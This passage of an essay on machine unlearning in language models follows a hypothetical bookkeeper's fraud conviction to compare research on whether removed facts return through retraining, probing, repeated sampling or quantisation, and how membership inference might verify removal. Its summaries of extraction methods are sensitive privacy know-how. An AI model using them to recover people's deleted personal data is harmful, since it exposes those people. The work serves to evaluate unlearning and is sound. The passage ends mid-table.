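With a private model, she depends on one company to keep its filters working and its weights secure for as long as the model exists, and to guard the training data. OpenAI keeps old raw datasets in a restricted archive, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada thinks the raw data probably includes pages that websites have since taken down. The full article about Marrendal could be among them, whatever the weights contain. The regulators warn that such large collections may attract attackers. Someone who thinks silence is enough can answer that this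 is a reason to delete the archive, which is much easier than changing the weights.

A model could also act on a fact without disclosing it. Suppose a recruiter asks for a ranking of ten bookkeepers and the model puts Marrendal last because of her fraud conviction. The ranking doesn't mention the conviction, so a filter that looks for mentions of it would miss this. Blocking her name would prevent the ranking, but might also exclude her from the recruiter's search. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter should therefore ask that the model neither disclose the fact nor use it. An auditor could test this in part by replacing her name with an invented one, leaving the rest of her CV unchanged, and checking over many runs whether her position improves.

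It is unclear how often this would happen. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists discrimination based on accurate information among the risks to which OpenAI exposed people, but doesn't describe a case of it. If Allen-Zhu and Li's results carry over, a conviction mentioned in one training article might have little effect on how the model ranks her. A conviction that many pages discuss in different words seems more likely to affect her ranking.

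The remaining disagreement is whether holding the fact wrongs Marrendal even if nobody learns it and the model never uses it. Doctors and courts hold sensitive facts about people without wronging them, but they need those facts for their work and have duties in handling them. A chatbot company has no comparable need to know about her conviction, and she never agreed to let it have the article.

The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta took a position close to this. They found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent to use scraped personal data and could not obtain it, and that its new safeguards didn't make up for this. The federal commissioner, applying a more flexible law, accepted the same safeguards. An EU proposal would also accept protection of outputs in some circumstances. Experiments can't settle whether possession alone is wrong, but they can show how much control a silent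 model leaves to the company that holds it. If a short training run makes the model state the conviction again, Marrendal's privacy depends on nobody with access to the weights doing one.

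## Whether a forgotten fact returns after a little more training

In a relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model a little further and then ask it about the facts it should have lost. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes such a model on court reports that never mention Marrendal. If her conviction is gone from the weights, this training can't bring it back, just as it couldn't teach the conviction to a model that never saw the newspaper article. If the developer only blocked access to the conviction, the training may undo the block.

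Anyone with a model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service can train the model further. A forgotten fact can also return without an attacker, because developers keep training their own models for new tasks.

### Recovering a fact or teaching it again

The simplest test is to train the model again on the text it was meant to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did this with BLADE, their method for making a model uncertain about deleted text. After one pass through TOFU's deleted questions and answers, BLADE's composite score for forgetting and usefulness lost an average of 69% of its value. The score of its closest rival, PDU, lost 61%.

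But the training text contained the answers. A model that had never encountered TOFU's invented authors would also have learned something from it, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues didn't run the same test on the retrained reference model. So their result doesn't show which facts BLADE left in the weights and which the test put back. They accept that the method is weak here, and think it changes the model only just enough to remove traces of the data from its output.

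Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a baseline for how quickly facts return, nobody can call 50 training steps few or many. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a retrained model as the baseline and compares it with several unlearned versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on TOFU's forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly regained the deleted answers. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed this down, but not to the retrained model's pace. The retrained model had to learn the answers from scratch, so the others probably learned faster because unlearning had left something behind.

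### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid teaching the answers by training on one group of forgotten facts and asking about another. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the court had convicted Marrendal of theft instead of fraud, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

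Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the model's answers. They take 785 facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After making the model unlearn all of them, they retrain it on 628 and test it on the remaining 157. Because the facts are nearly independent, a large improvement on the 157 has to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They use ordinary sentences for the unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the retraining and testing, to check that the model has lost the facts and not only one way of stating them.

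They applied this to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

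For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on material the model was meant to retain to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the events.

Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so if the original model scores about 68%, a completely ignorant one would still have a recovery rate of about 37%. A rate of 88% is far above that, so these methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

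### Random birthdays

Marrendal's birth date is closer to Deeb and Roger's other test, which used random birth years for people with randomly generated names. No model could have known these in advance, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on them. They also gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birth years, a control that most relearning studies lack. Its best accuracy on the test questions was 31.2%, slightly above 25%, probably because the researchers reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths. Retraining on some birth years therefore taught the model almost nothing about the others.

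RMU still had a high recovery rate on the birthdays, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, close to the 31.2% accuracy of the model that never learned them. By this test, the two methods came close to making the original model ignorant of the birthdays.

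This result is more convincing because the test can detect hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger showed this in another experiment by deliberately building a model with hidden birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the original knowledge had to remain. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

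However, Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from a short fine-tuning run are easier to remove than facts from pretraining, because fine-tuning may change a model only superficially. TOFU also teaches its facts about invented authors through a short fine-tuning run, so a method that passes its tests may still fail to remove Marrendal's conviction.

The design also suggests how her conviction could realistically come back. Suppose the developer removes the convictions of 785 people from the model at their request. A journalist identifies 628 of them from old newspapers and fine-tunes the model on their cases. The model might then answer questions about the other 157, including Marrendal, although the journalist's data contained nothing about her.

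### Text that doesn't contain the answer

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether retraining a model on related text could bring back a forgotten detail that the text left out. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they chose one book, removed every question that mentioned it, and retrained the model on some of the remaining questions. Before retraining, the model gave a wrong title, "Tensor Law", when asked about the works of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After retraining on text that mentioned only another of his books, it gave the omitted title, "Le Petit Sultan".

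The researchers ran a similar experiment with Llama 2 and the Harry Potter books, recovering Hermione Granger's name by retraining the model on excerpts that never mentioned her. In both experiments, the missing words came back in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More retraining didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

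Hu and colleagues suggest that training a model on one fact can help it recover related facts it had forgotten. If so, the pages about Marrendal's job could be the greatest risk to her, because they are public and the developer has good reason to keep them in the training data.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the text matters more than its subject. They asked Llama 2 for the full names of forgotten TOFU authors, given details such as their place and date of birth. They then compared two kinds of retraining text. One contained other questions about the same authors, while the other asked for the full names of different authors in the same wording as the test. They measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

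similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer text)

The similarly worded questions scored 0.4513 against the test questions, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.2349. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors brought back none of the names, while training on the similarly worded ones brought names back within a few updates. The pattern also held for NPO and for SCRUB, another unlearning method. SCRUB made the model forget the names sooner, but its effect was the easiest to reverse.

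This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained their names. One was where Al-Kuwaiti was born, while the test question was who was born there. Models often have trouble reversing a fact in this way, which may explain part of the difference. But it can't explain how questions about other people brought the names back.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded that models recover forgotten facts because the retraining text covers a related subject. Yoon and colleagues argue that its comparison was unfair because larger retraining datasets produced more updates. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

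A fine-tuning service could refuse training data that mentions Marrendal, but it could hardly refuse every report of a conviction. If the finding carries over from TOFU's questions to news articles, training on a law firm's collection of ordinary court reports would be more likely to restore the model's knowledge of her conviction than training on a profile of her employer.

### When retraining fails to bring anything back

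Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 2025) call forgetting reversible if a short training run restores the model's original performance, and irreversible if performance stays low. They count irreversible forgetting as successful unlearning only if performance drops just on the data the model was meant to forget. They tested six unlearning methods, mainly on scientific abstracts and code with Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, and on mathematics with a model of similar size.

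After one deletion request, gradient ascent at the highest setting tested reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 60.3%. Training on that set again raised it to 76.9%. The table shows the results after 100 successive requests at two learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights.

| Learning rate | Data | Original accuracy | After gradient ascent | After relearning |
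|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000005 | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the lower rate, the model seemed ruined but recovered almost completely. A short training run could hardly have taught it to handle scientific writing and code from scratch, so most of its ability must have survived. The evidence that its knowledge of the forget set survived is weaker. The model's final accuracy on that set was higher than the original model's, which suggests that relearning also taught it some of the text.

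At the higher rate, the forgetting was permanent, but the model was useless. For repeated requests to Yi-6B, Xu and colleagues report no combination of method and setting that kept the forget set lost and the retain set close to its original accuracy. A low score after relearning can therefore mean that the model no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in a later comparison, where the unlearned models that recovered little had often lost their general abilities. Two versions of RMU that had made more targeted changes regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material.

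### Why a short run can be enough

One explanation is that unlearning leaves a memory in place and adds something that cancels it. Suppose several neurons together add 6 points to the model's score for "fraud" after Marrendal's name. Removing the fact would reduce their contribution to zero. Unlearning could instead leave those 6 points in place and train other neurons to subtract 7. The model would stop answering "fraud" in both cases. But if later training weakened the subtraction from 7 to 2, the score would rise to 4 and the answer could return.

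In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. With most unlearning methods, the negative influence grew much more than the positive influence shrank. This growth was mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens exchange information, so the models may have been cutting the connection between a name and a fact they still held.

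Yoon and colleagues offer a related explanation for their results. The answers in their forget set shared the phrase "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name each time. Unlearning made the shared phrase much less likely but affected the names less. Retraining on similarly worded answers restored the phrase, and the model could then complete it with the name.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the differences between texts, and many texts share them. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed activations along these dominant directions, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Using a simplified, linear model of training, they derive

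share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. If a certain number of steps reverses 95% of the change along one direction, the same number reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Other people's court cases would probably use the same dominant directions as Marrendal's, so retraining on them could undo most of what the developer had changed.

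These explanations are compatible, since new opposing neurons could act mainly along the dominant directions. Under each explanation, the problem comes from how current methods unlearn, so better methods might avoid it.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so the training has to change the model along directions that are harder to restore. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update. They tested both with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original direction.

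The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Deeb and Roger's questions about the years of events. The retraining used other events from the same set. MMLU is a broad exam, used here to check whether the model kept its general knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | Not applicable | 65.1% |
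| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The last row is the strongest evidence here that developers can make a model forget after training. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, and it kept nearly all of its general knowledge. After retraining, it was about as accurate as Deeb and Roger's model that had never learned the birthdays, although the questions were different. Most of the improvement came from CIR, however, since MCU alone left RMU at 54.9%.

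Yang and colleagues tried to directly prevent the cancelling neurons from forming. Their method, SSIUU, penalises any growth in negative influence, so unlearning has to reduce the positive influence instead. They tested it on celebrity facts in Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights by retraining the unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and asking it about the rest. Retraining raised accuracy from 0% to 68.4% after unlearning with gradient ascent and to 52.6% with RMU, but only to 18.3% with NPO and 14.8% with SSIUU.

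The starting point of 0% is misleading because the researchers left out the questions that the unlearned model got right by chance. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed afresh would be right about a third of the time. The scores for gradient ascent and RMU clearly show recovery, but those for NPO and SSIUU could come from changed guesses, so they don't show which of those two methods makes a model forget more. The same problem affects the test with 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where no method scored above 33.3% on Llama. On another model, Qwen 2.5, gradient ascent reached 63.6% after that unrelated training, which guessing can't explain.

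Yang and colleagues made the model forget 40 TOFU questions, then retrained it on four of them. After unlearning with RMU, this retraining raised the overlap between the model's replies and the right answers to the other questions from 14.0% to 88.0%, almost as high as before unlearning. With SSIUU, the overlap rose from 17.8% to 31.8%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report an overlap of 40.9% for a copy of the same model that was never trained on its forget set, which was the same size. SSIUU's increase may therefore only mean that the model had relearned how TOFU's answers usually sound, though the comparison is rough because the training runs differed.

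Yoon and colleagues kept the same unlearning method, gradient ascent, but had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set's questions in many ways so that the method couldn't succeed by suppressing one shared phrase. When the model was retrained after 50 steps of unlearning, none of the forgotten authors' names came back. The model also forgot faster, which did less damage to the rest of its knowledge. Its average score on retained authors was still poor at 0.31, but higher than the 0.16 it scored after unlearning the original questions. The retraining questions kept the original wording, which the paraphrases no longer resembled, so an attacker who retrained on text similar to the paraphrases might do better.

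Another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights where small changes in any direction barely affect the loss, so that a little more training shouldn't undo the forgetting. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped only slightly and inconsistently, and often made the model less useful.

Some defences also fail when the attacker tries harder. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of unwanted material to make fine-tuning on it difficult. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths against it, and the protected model did as well as the original after fine-tuning. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 21 attacks and defences in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* and concluded that existing defences generally lack robustness. How well some of them worked depended heavily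 on how many examples the attacker had. MCU's good result is more recent, but it would be more convincing if it held up under a search as wide as the one that defeated RepNoise.

### Who could carry out the training

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that their relearning test assumes a powerful attacker who already has both the model's weights and the deleted data, and so would learn nothing new about Marrendal. This is a fair defence of BLADE, but it doesn't apply to the experiments in which the retraining text left out the answers.

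A developer that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning only has to worry about its own updates, and it can ask the model about Marrendal again after each one. Once the weights are public, nobody can check every copy. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models trained on filtered data largely avoid the problem of facts returning after further training.

Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Their test also needs hundreds of facts that the developer removed in the same way. If Marrendal were the only person to make a request, there would be no other forgotten convictions to train on, and one right answer about her could be a lucky guess.

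## Whether a forgotten fact can be read out without retraining

When a relearning test recovers a fact, the developer can argue that the extra training put it back. Tests that don't retrain the model avoid this objection. A tester can inspect the model's activations, ask the same question hundreds of times, or round the weights to fewer digits. Anyone with a chat window can repeat a question, and many companies round weights to save memory.

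But these tests can give a false alarm. Someone who keeps asking what crime Marrendal committed will eventually get the answer "fraud" from a model that never saw her name. A tester therefore needs to know how often the same method succeeds on a model that never learned the fact.

### Reading the layers before the answer

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried to recover facts they had edited out of the model GPT-J. They used ROME, a method that edits a single feed-forward layer, to replace the model's correct answer with "dummy". They did this separately for 587 facts the model had known, each with a one-token answer.

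A model scores every token by multiplying its last layer's activations by an output matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. The deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers and disappeared only towards the end. Patil and colleagues collected the highest-ranked tokens from several layers, or the tokens whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. The right answer was among the candidates 38% of the time when they allowed up to 20 per question, and 18% of the time when they allowed only one. Another editing method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers, but on a second set of questions, reading the layers still recovered 89% of the answers it had deleted.

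They also tried rewording the question without using the layers. Twenty answers to different wordings recovered 29% of the facts. An attacker can do this without the weights, so it is the more realistic threat to Marrendal if the developer keeps the model private.

Patil and colleagues allow 20 candidate answers because an attacker may be able to check them, as with password guesses, or act on all of them, for example by harassing someone at every possible email address. This makes sense for a phone number but less for Marrendal's conviction, because a list of 20 common offences would include fraud even if the model held no information about the case. Some of the 38% may likewise be answers that a model without the fact would have included among 20 plausible ones.

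The paper's best defence edits the model so that probability is spread as evenly as possible over all tokens at several layers. This reduced recovery of the deleted facts from the layers to 2.4%, but rewording the question still recovered 28%. Adding reworded questions to the edit protected against those wordings but not new ones.

### Training a probe on what is left

The logit lens works only if an earlier layer holds the fact in a form that the output matrix can decode. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They froze each unlearned model, gave every layer its own copy of the output matrix, and trained each copy as a probe that writes out answers token by token. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested them on the rest.

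Researchers tested the unlearning methods NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and RMU on TOFU's invented authors, and five methods on MUSE's news articles. One news question asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe a few layers before the end produced the correct answer, 2005, for all three. On the news questions, probes on the final layers scored higher than the models' own answers for every unlearning method.

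Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can hide a fact from its output without losing it. The probabilities of the next token depend only on the differences between token scores. If the only options are "fraud" with a score of 2 and "theft" with a score of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. So if the model marks Marrendal's conviction by moving its activations in a direction that raises every score equally, the mark has no effect on the output, but a probe can still read it. More generally, they show that

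information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

where μ is the average position along that direction for each possible answer, Var(μ) is its variance, and ε measures how unequally the direction moves the token scores. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, however much the activations contain. This proves that such hiding is possible. It doesn't prove that NPO or RMU works this way.

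The usual objection to probes is that they can learn the fact from their own training data. A probe trained on the sentence "Ilse Marrendal was convicted of fraud" may answer "fraud" for that reason alone. Testing the probe on different questions helps, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If an author's questions are split between the training and test sets, the probe can learn the author's genre from one question and use it to answer another. The news test is limited by its size, since it has only 100 short questions, which leaves 20 for testing.

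The logit lens avoids the objection because it uses the model's own output matrix and needs no training. Another control is to train the same probe on a model that never saw the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their probes with the original model and with the unlearned models' own answers, but not with such a model. This matters because unlearned models often produce nonsense, and a probe could improve on their answers just by learning to guess a likely year or name. The results suggest that the facts are still in the activations, but they don't show how much of the recovery is guesswork.

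Benchmark designers are also cautious about probes. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) includes a probing test but leaves it out of its comparison of metrics, because every metric got a perfect robustness score on TOFU, so the test couldn't tell them apart. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports probing separately, on the grounds that a trained probe's predictions aren't directly comparable to the model's own output.

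Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a fix called PARS, which trains probes to recover the forget set from several layers while training the model to make this harder. After PARS, a 1-billion-weight model answered 13.0% of TOFU's forgotten questions correctly, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 26.7% before unlearning. The paper's introduction calls this perfect forgetting, but its results table contradicts that. PARS took about two hours longer to run than NPO. It resisted retraining on some of the news articles better than NPO did, but it did no better on TOFU. A model that resists one kind of probe may still be readable by another, as with LEACE, whose guarantee covers only linear predictors.

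### Asking the same question two hundred times

Most benchmarks make the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Chat services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A model that normally says it doesn't know Marrendal may therefore occasionally say that she committed fraud. If it does so with probability p, the chance that this happens at least once in k answers is

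1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing the conviction, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 10 answers, 47% in 64 and 87% in 200. A tester who asks only once will probably conclude that the model has forgotten it.

In *Leak@k* (2025), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues turn this into a measure. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k attempts. If answers are simply right or wrong, it is the chance of at least one right answer. They generate 200 answers to each question and count the number c that are right. They then estimate

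leak@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of the 200 answers name fraud, leak@64 is about 54%.

The table shows their results for TOFU, with a model of about 1 billion weights that had to forget 20 authors. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO, unrelated to the BLUR relearning benchmark.

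| Model | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That looks too strong given the second row, where a model never trained on the authors still produced a right answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 attempts. Most of what the test counts as leakage after NPO could therefore be guessing. The original model scored 26 points above this reference model and the NPO model scored 12 points above it, so by this measure NPO removed about half of the original model's advantage. Gradient difference removed about a fifth, and BLUR-NPO scored below the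 reference.

For example, researchers asked several models for the new number of the Polish 666 bus to Hel, which had been renumbered 669. The unlearned models produced 669 in one of 64 attempts, but so did the retrained model, which had never seen the article. 669 is an obvious guess because it is close to the old number.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. One of these, top-p, limits the model to the most probable tokens, those whose probabilities together reach p. When the researchers set it to 0.2 on TOFU, repeating the question barely increased the leakage, even when other settings favoured variety. A company can therefore reduce the risk in its own chatbot, but not in copies of the model it has released.

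RULE, the proposed repair, samples many answers during unlearning and adds those that reveal the fact to the forget set for the next round. The resulting model almost never gives the right answer and remains useful on other questions. But it overshoots, as BLADE did, and scores far below the retrained reference. If a model suggested theft, forgery and assault over hundreds of answers about Marrendal but never fraud, the omission would hint that fraud was the forgotten fact.

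Someone who doesn't already know the answer learns more from how often it appears than from whether it appears at all. Suppose an employer asks a model about a bookkeeper 200 times. If two answers mention fraud and 40 others mention theft, the employer learns very little. If 150 mention fraud, and the model mentions it in only a few answers about other bookkeepers, the employer has good reason to suspect that the model contains information about her.

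### Rounding the weights

Companies often use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of NPO, found that quantisation can undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE. When these methods included a term to preserve other knowledge, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantisation, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

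The rounding rule is

rounded weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where w is the original weight and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1, so the only possible values are multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14, both values round to 0.1 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, so the two weights stay different. This explains why rounding to 8 bits made little difference in the experiments.

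Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because developers try to change the model as little as possible when they make it unlearn something. MUSE used a learning rate of 0.00001 for unlearning, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. After rounding, the unlearned model can end up with almost the same weights as the rounded original.

The table shows how well models answered questions about the forgotten news articles and how closely their continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the books. Both scores are out of 100. The two unlearning methods included ordinary training on the retain set.

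| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Harry Potter, full precision | Harry Potter, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 28.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 46.1 | 51.4 | 0.4 | 66.0 |

The averages of 21% and 83% are hard to interpret alone, because the retrained model gets about half of the original's score on the news questions without having seen the articles. But the retrained model's scores barely change after rounding, whereas gradient ascent's news score rises almost to the rounded original's. NPO's score for continuing Harry Potter passages rises from almost nothing to nearly five times the reference. A model can't guess long passages word for word, and this kind of rounding uses no text, so the passages must still have been in the unlearned weights.

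Zhang and colleagues propose SURE, which uses a larger learning rate but changes only the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set. It reduced NPO's Harry Potter score at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0, but the score on related material that the model should keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary unlearning works only in a very small region around the new weights, so even a small shift can reverse it. Their method imitates rounding during unlearning and updates only selected layers. With it, gradient ascent scored 28.3 and NPO 34.3 on the forgotten news questions at 4 bits, both slightly below the rounded reference. However, their scores on retained news were 32.8 and 37.2, compared with the reference's 46.5.

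Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, get similar protection with MASC, a method that stops training once most of the tokens to be forgotten are no longer clearly more likely than their closest alternatives. At 4 bits, MASC scored 28.8 on the forgotten news questions, compared with 35.4 for their retrained model. SimNPO failed badly in the same comparison, with its Harry Potter score rising from 0 to 71.3 after rounding. MASC trains small adapters instead of the whole model. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also finds that unlearning survives rounding much better when developers train adapters and merge them into the weights before rounding.

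Rounding doesn't always bring facts back. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined 150 unlearned models and found that many produced less of the forgotten material after rounding to 4 bits. When rounding does bring facts back, developers can probably fix the weakness, and they can easily test for it before release. But a model that passes may still reveal the fact in another way. Di Gennaro and colleagues warn that their privacy measurements don't show good guarantees.

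### Which tests recover the most

Qian and colleagues compared several of these tests under the same conditions. On questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, fine-tuning generally recovered more than rounding the model's weights to fewer bits, and fine-tuning on part of the forget set usually recovered the most. They also tried to recover RWKU's facts about celebrities by changing only the prompt. Prompts that a program had optimised to produce the right answer worked better than fixed changes such as translating the question. Altered prompts recovered more when combined with fine-tuning than alone. Defences worked better against altered prompts than against changes to the model.

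The test that recovers the most doesn't necessarily give the best evidence that the model had kept the fact. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set can teach the model something new, and an optimised prompt can push it towards the answer the tester wants. Rounding recovers less but adds no information about the forgotten text, so its results are easier to interpret. The Harry Potter result is the clearest evidence here of stored knowledge, although it concerns passages of text rather than facts about people. The logit lens adds no information either, and a single candidate that is right 18% of the time is harder to explain by guessing than a list of 20 candidates that includes the answer. Trained probes and repeated sampling give weaker evidence unless the score is well above that of a model that never learned the fact.

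Nobody has such a model for Marrendal, but a tester could compare her with invented people instead. They could take 1,000 made-up names that resemble hers, describe each person as a bookkeeper at a haulage firm, and measure how strongly the model's output or layers favour "fraud" for each of them and for Marrendal. If her score were higher than 990 of theirs, general assumptions about bookkeepers would be an unlikely explanation. An ordinary score would show only that this way of reading the model had found nothing.

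## Whether an outsider can verify that a fact is gone

Suppose the developer tells Marrendal that it has removed the newspaper article from its model. To check this, she has a chat window and perhaps a copy of the article. A regulator might also get the model's weights and training records. The usual way to check such a claim is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular record was in the training data.

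### Comparing a record with itself

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random selection of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a similar one that the model never saw. The attacker can query the model and must then guess whether the record was in the training data.

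A simple attack uses the model's loss on a record, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Training lowers the loss, so a low value suggests that the model was trained on the record. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A court report full of stock phrases may have a low loss in a model that was never trained on it, and an odd poem may have a high loss even after training.

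Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, half of them with the record and half without it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to the results from each half and calculates

Λ = likelihood of the observed result if the model saw the record / likelihood if it didn't

Suppose models trained without the article about Marrendal have an average loss of 3.0 on it, and models trained with it average 2.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developer's model has a loss of 2.75, Λ is about 20, so this result is about 20 times as likely from a model trained with the article as from one trained without it.

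The probability that the model saw an article also depends on what share of such articles the developer used. If the developer used half of them, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability from 50% to 95%. If the developer used one in a hundred, the same ratio raises it from 1% to only 17%.

### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. Average accuracy was also misleading for the simple loss test, which was right 60% of the time on an image classifier but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be training data.

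Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a test's true positive rate (the share of training records it flags) at a very low false positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly flags). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test, LiRA, flagged 8.4% of the training images in one standard dataset but only 1.4% of the training sentences in a small language model, although the model had seen each sentence 20 times. Average accuracy was slightly higher for the sentences, at 65.6% compared with 63.8% for the images, so it would have wrongly suggested that the language model leaked more.

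The table applies the language model's rates to 100,000 news articles.

| Articles in the training data | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged article was in the data |
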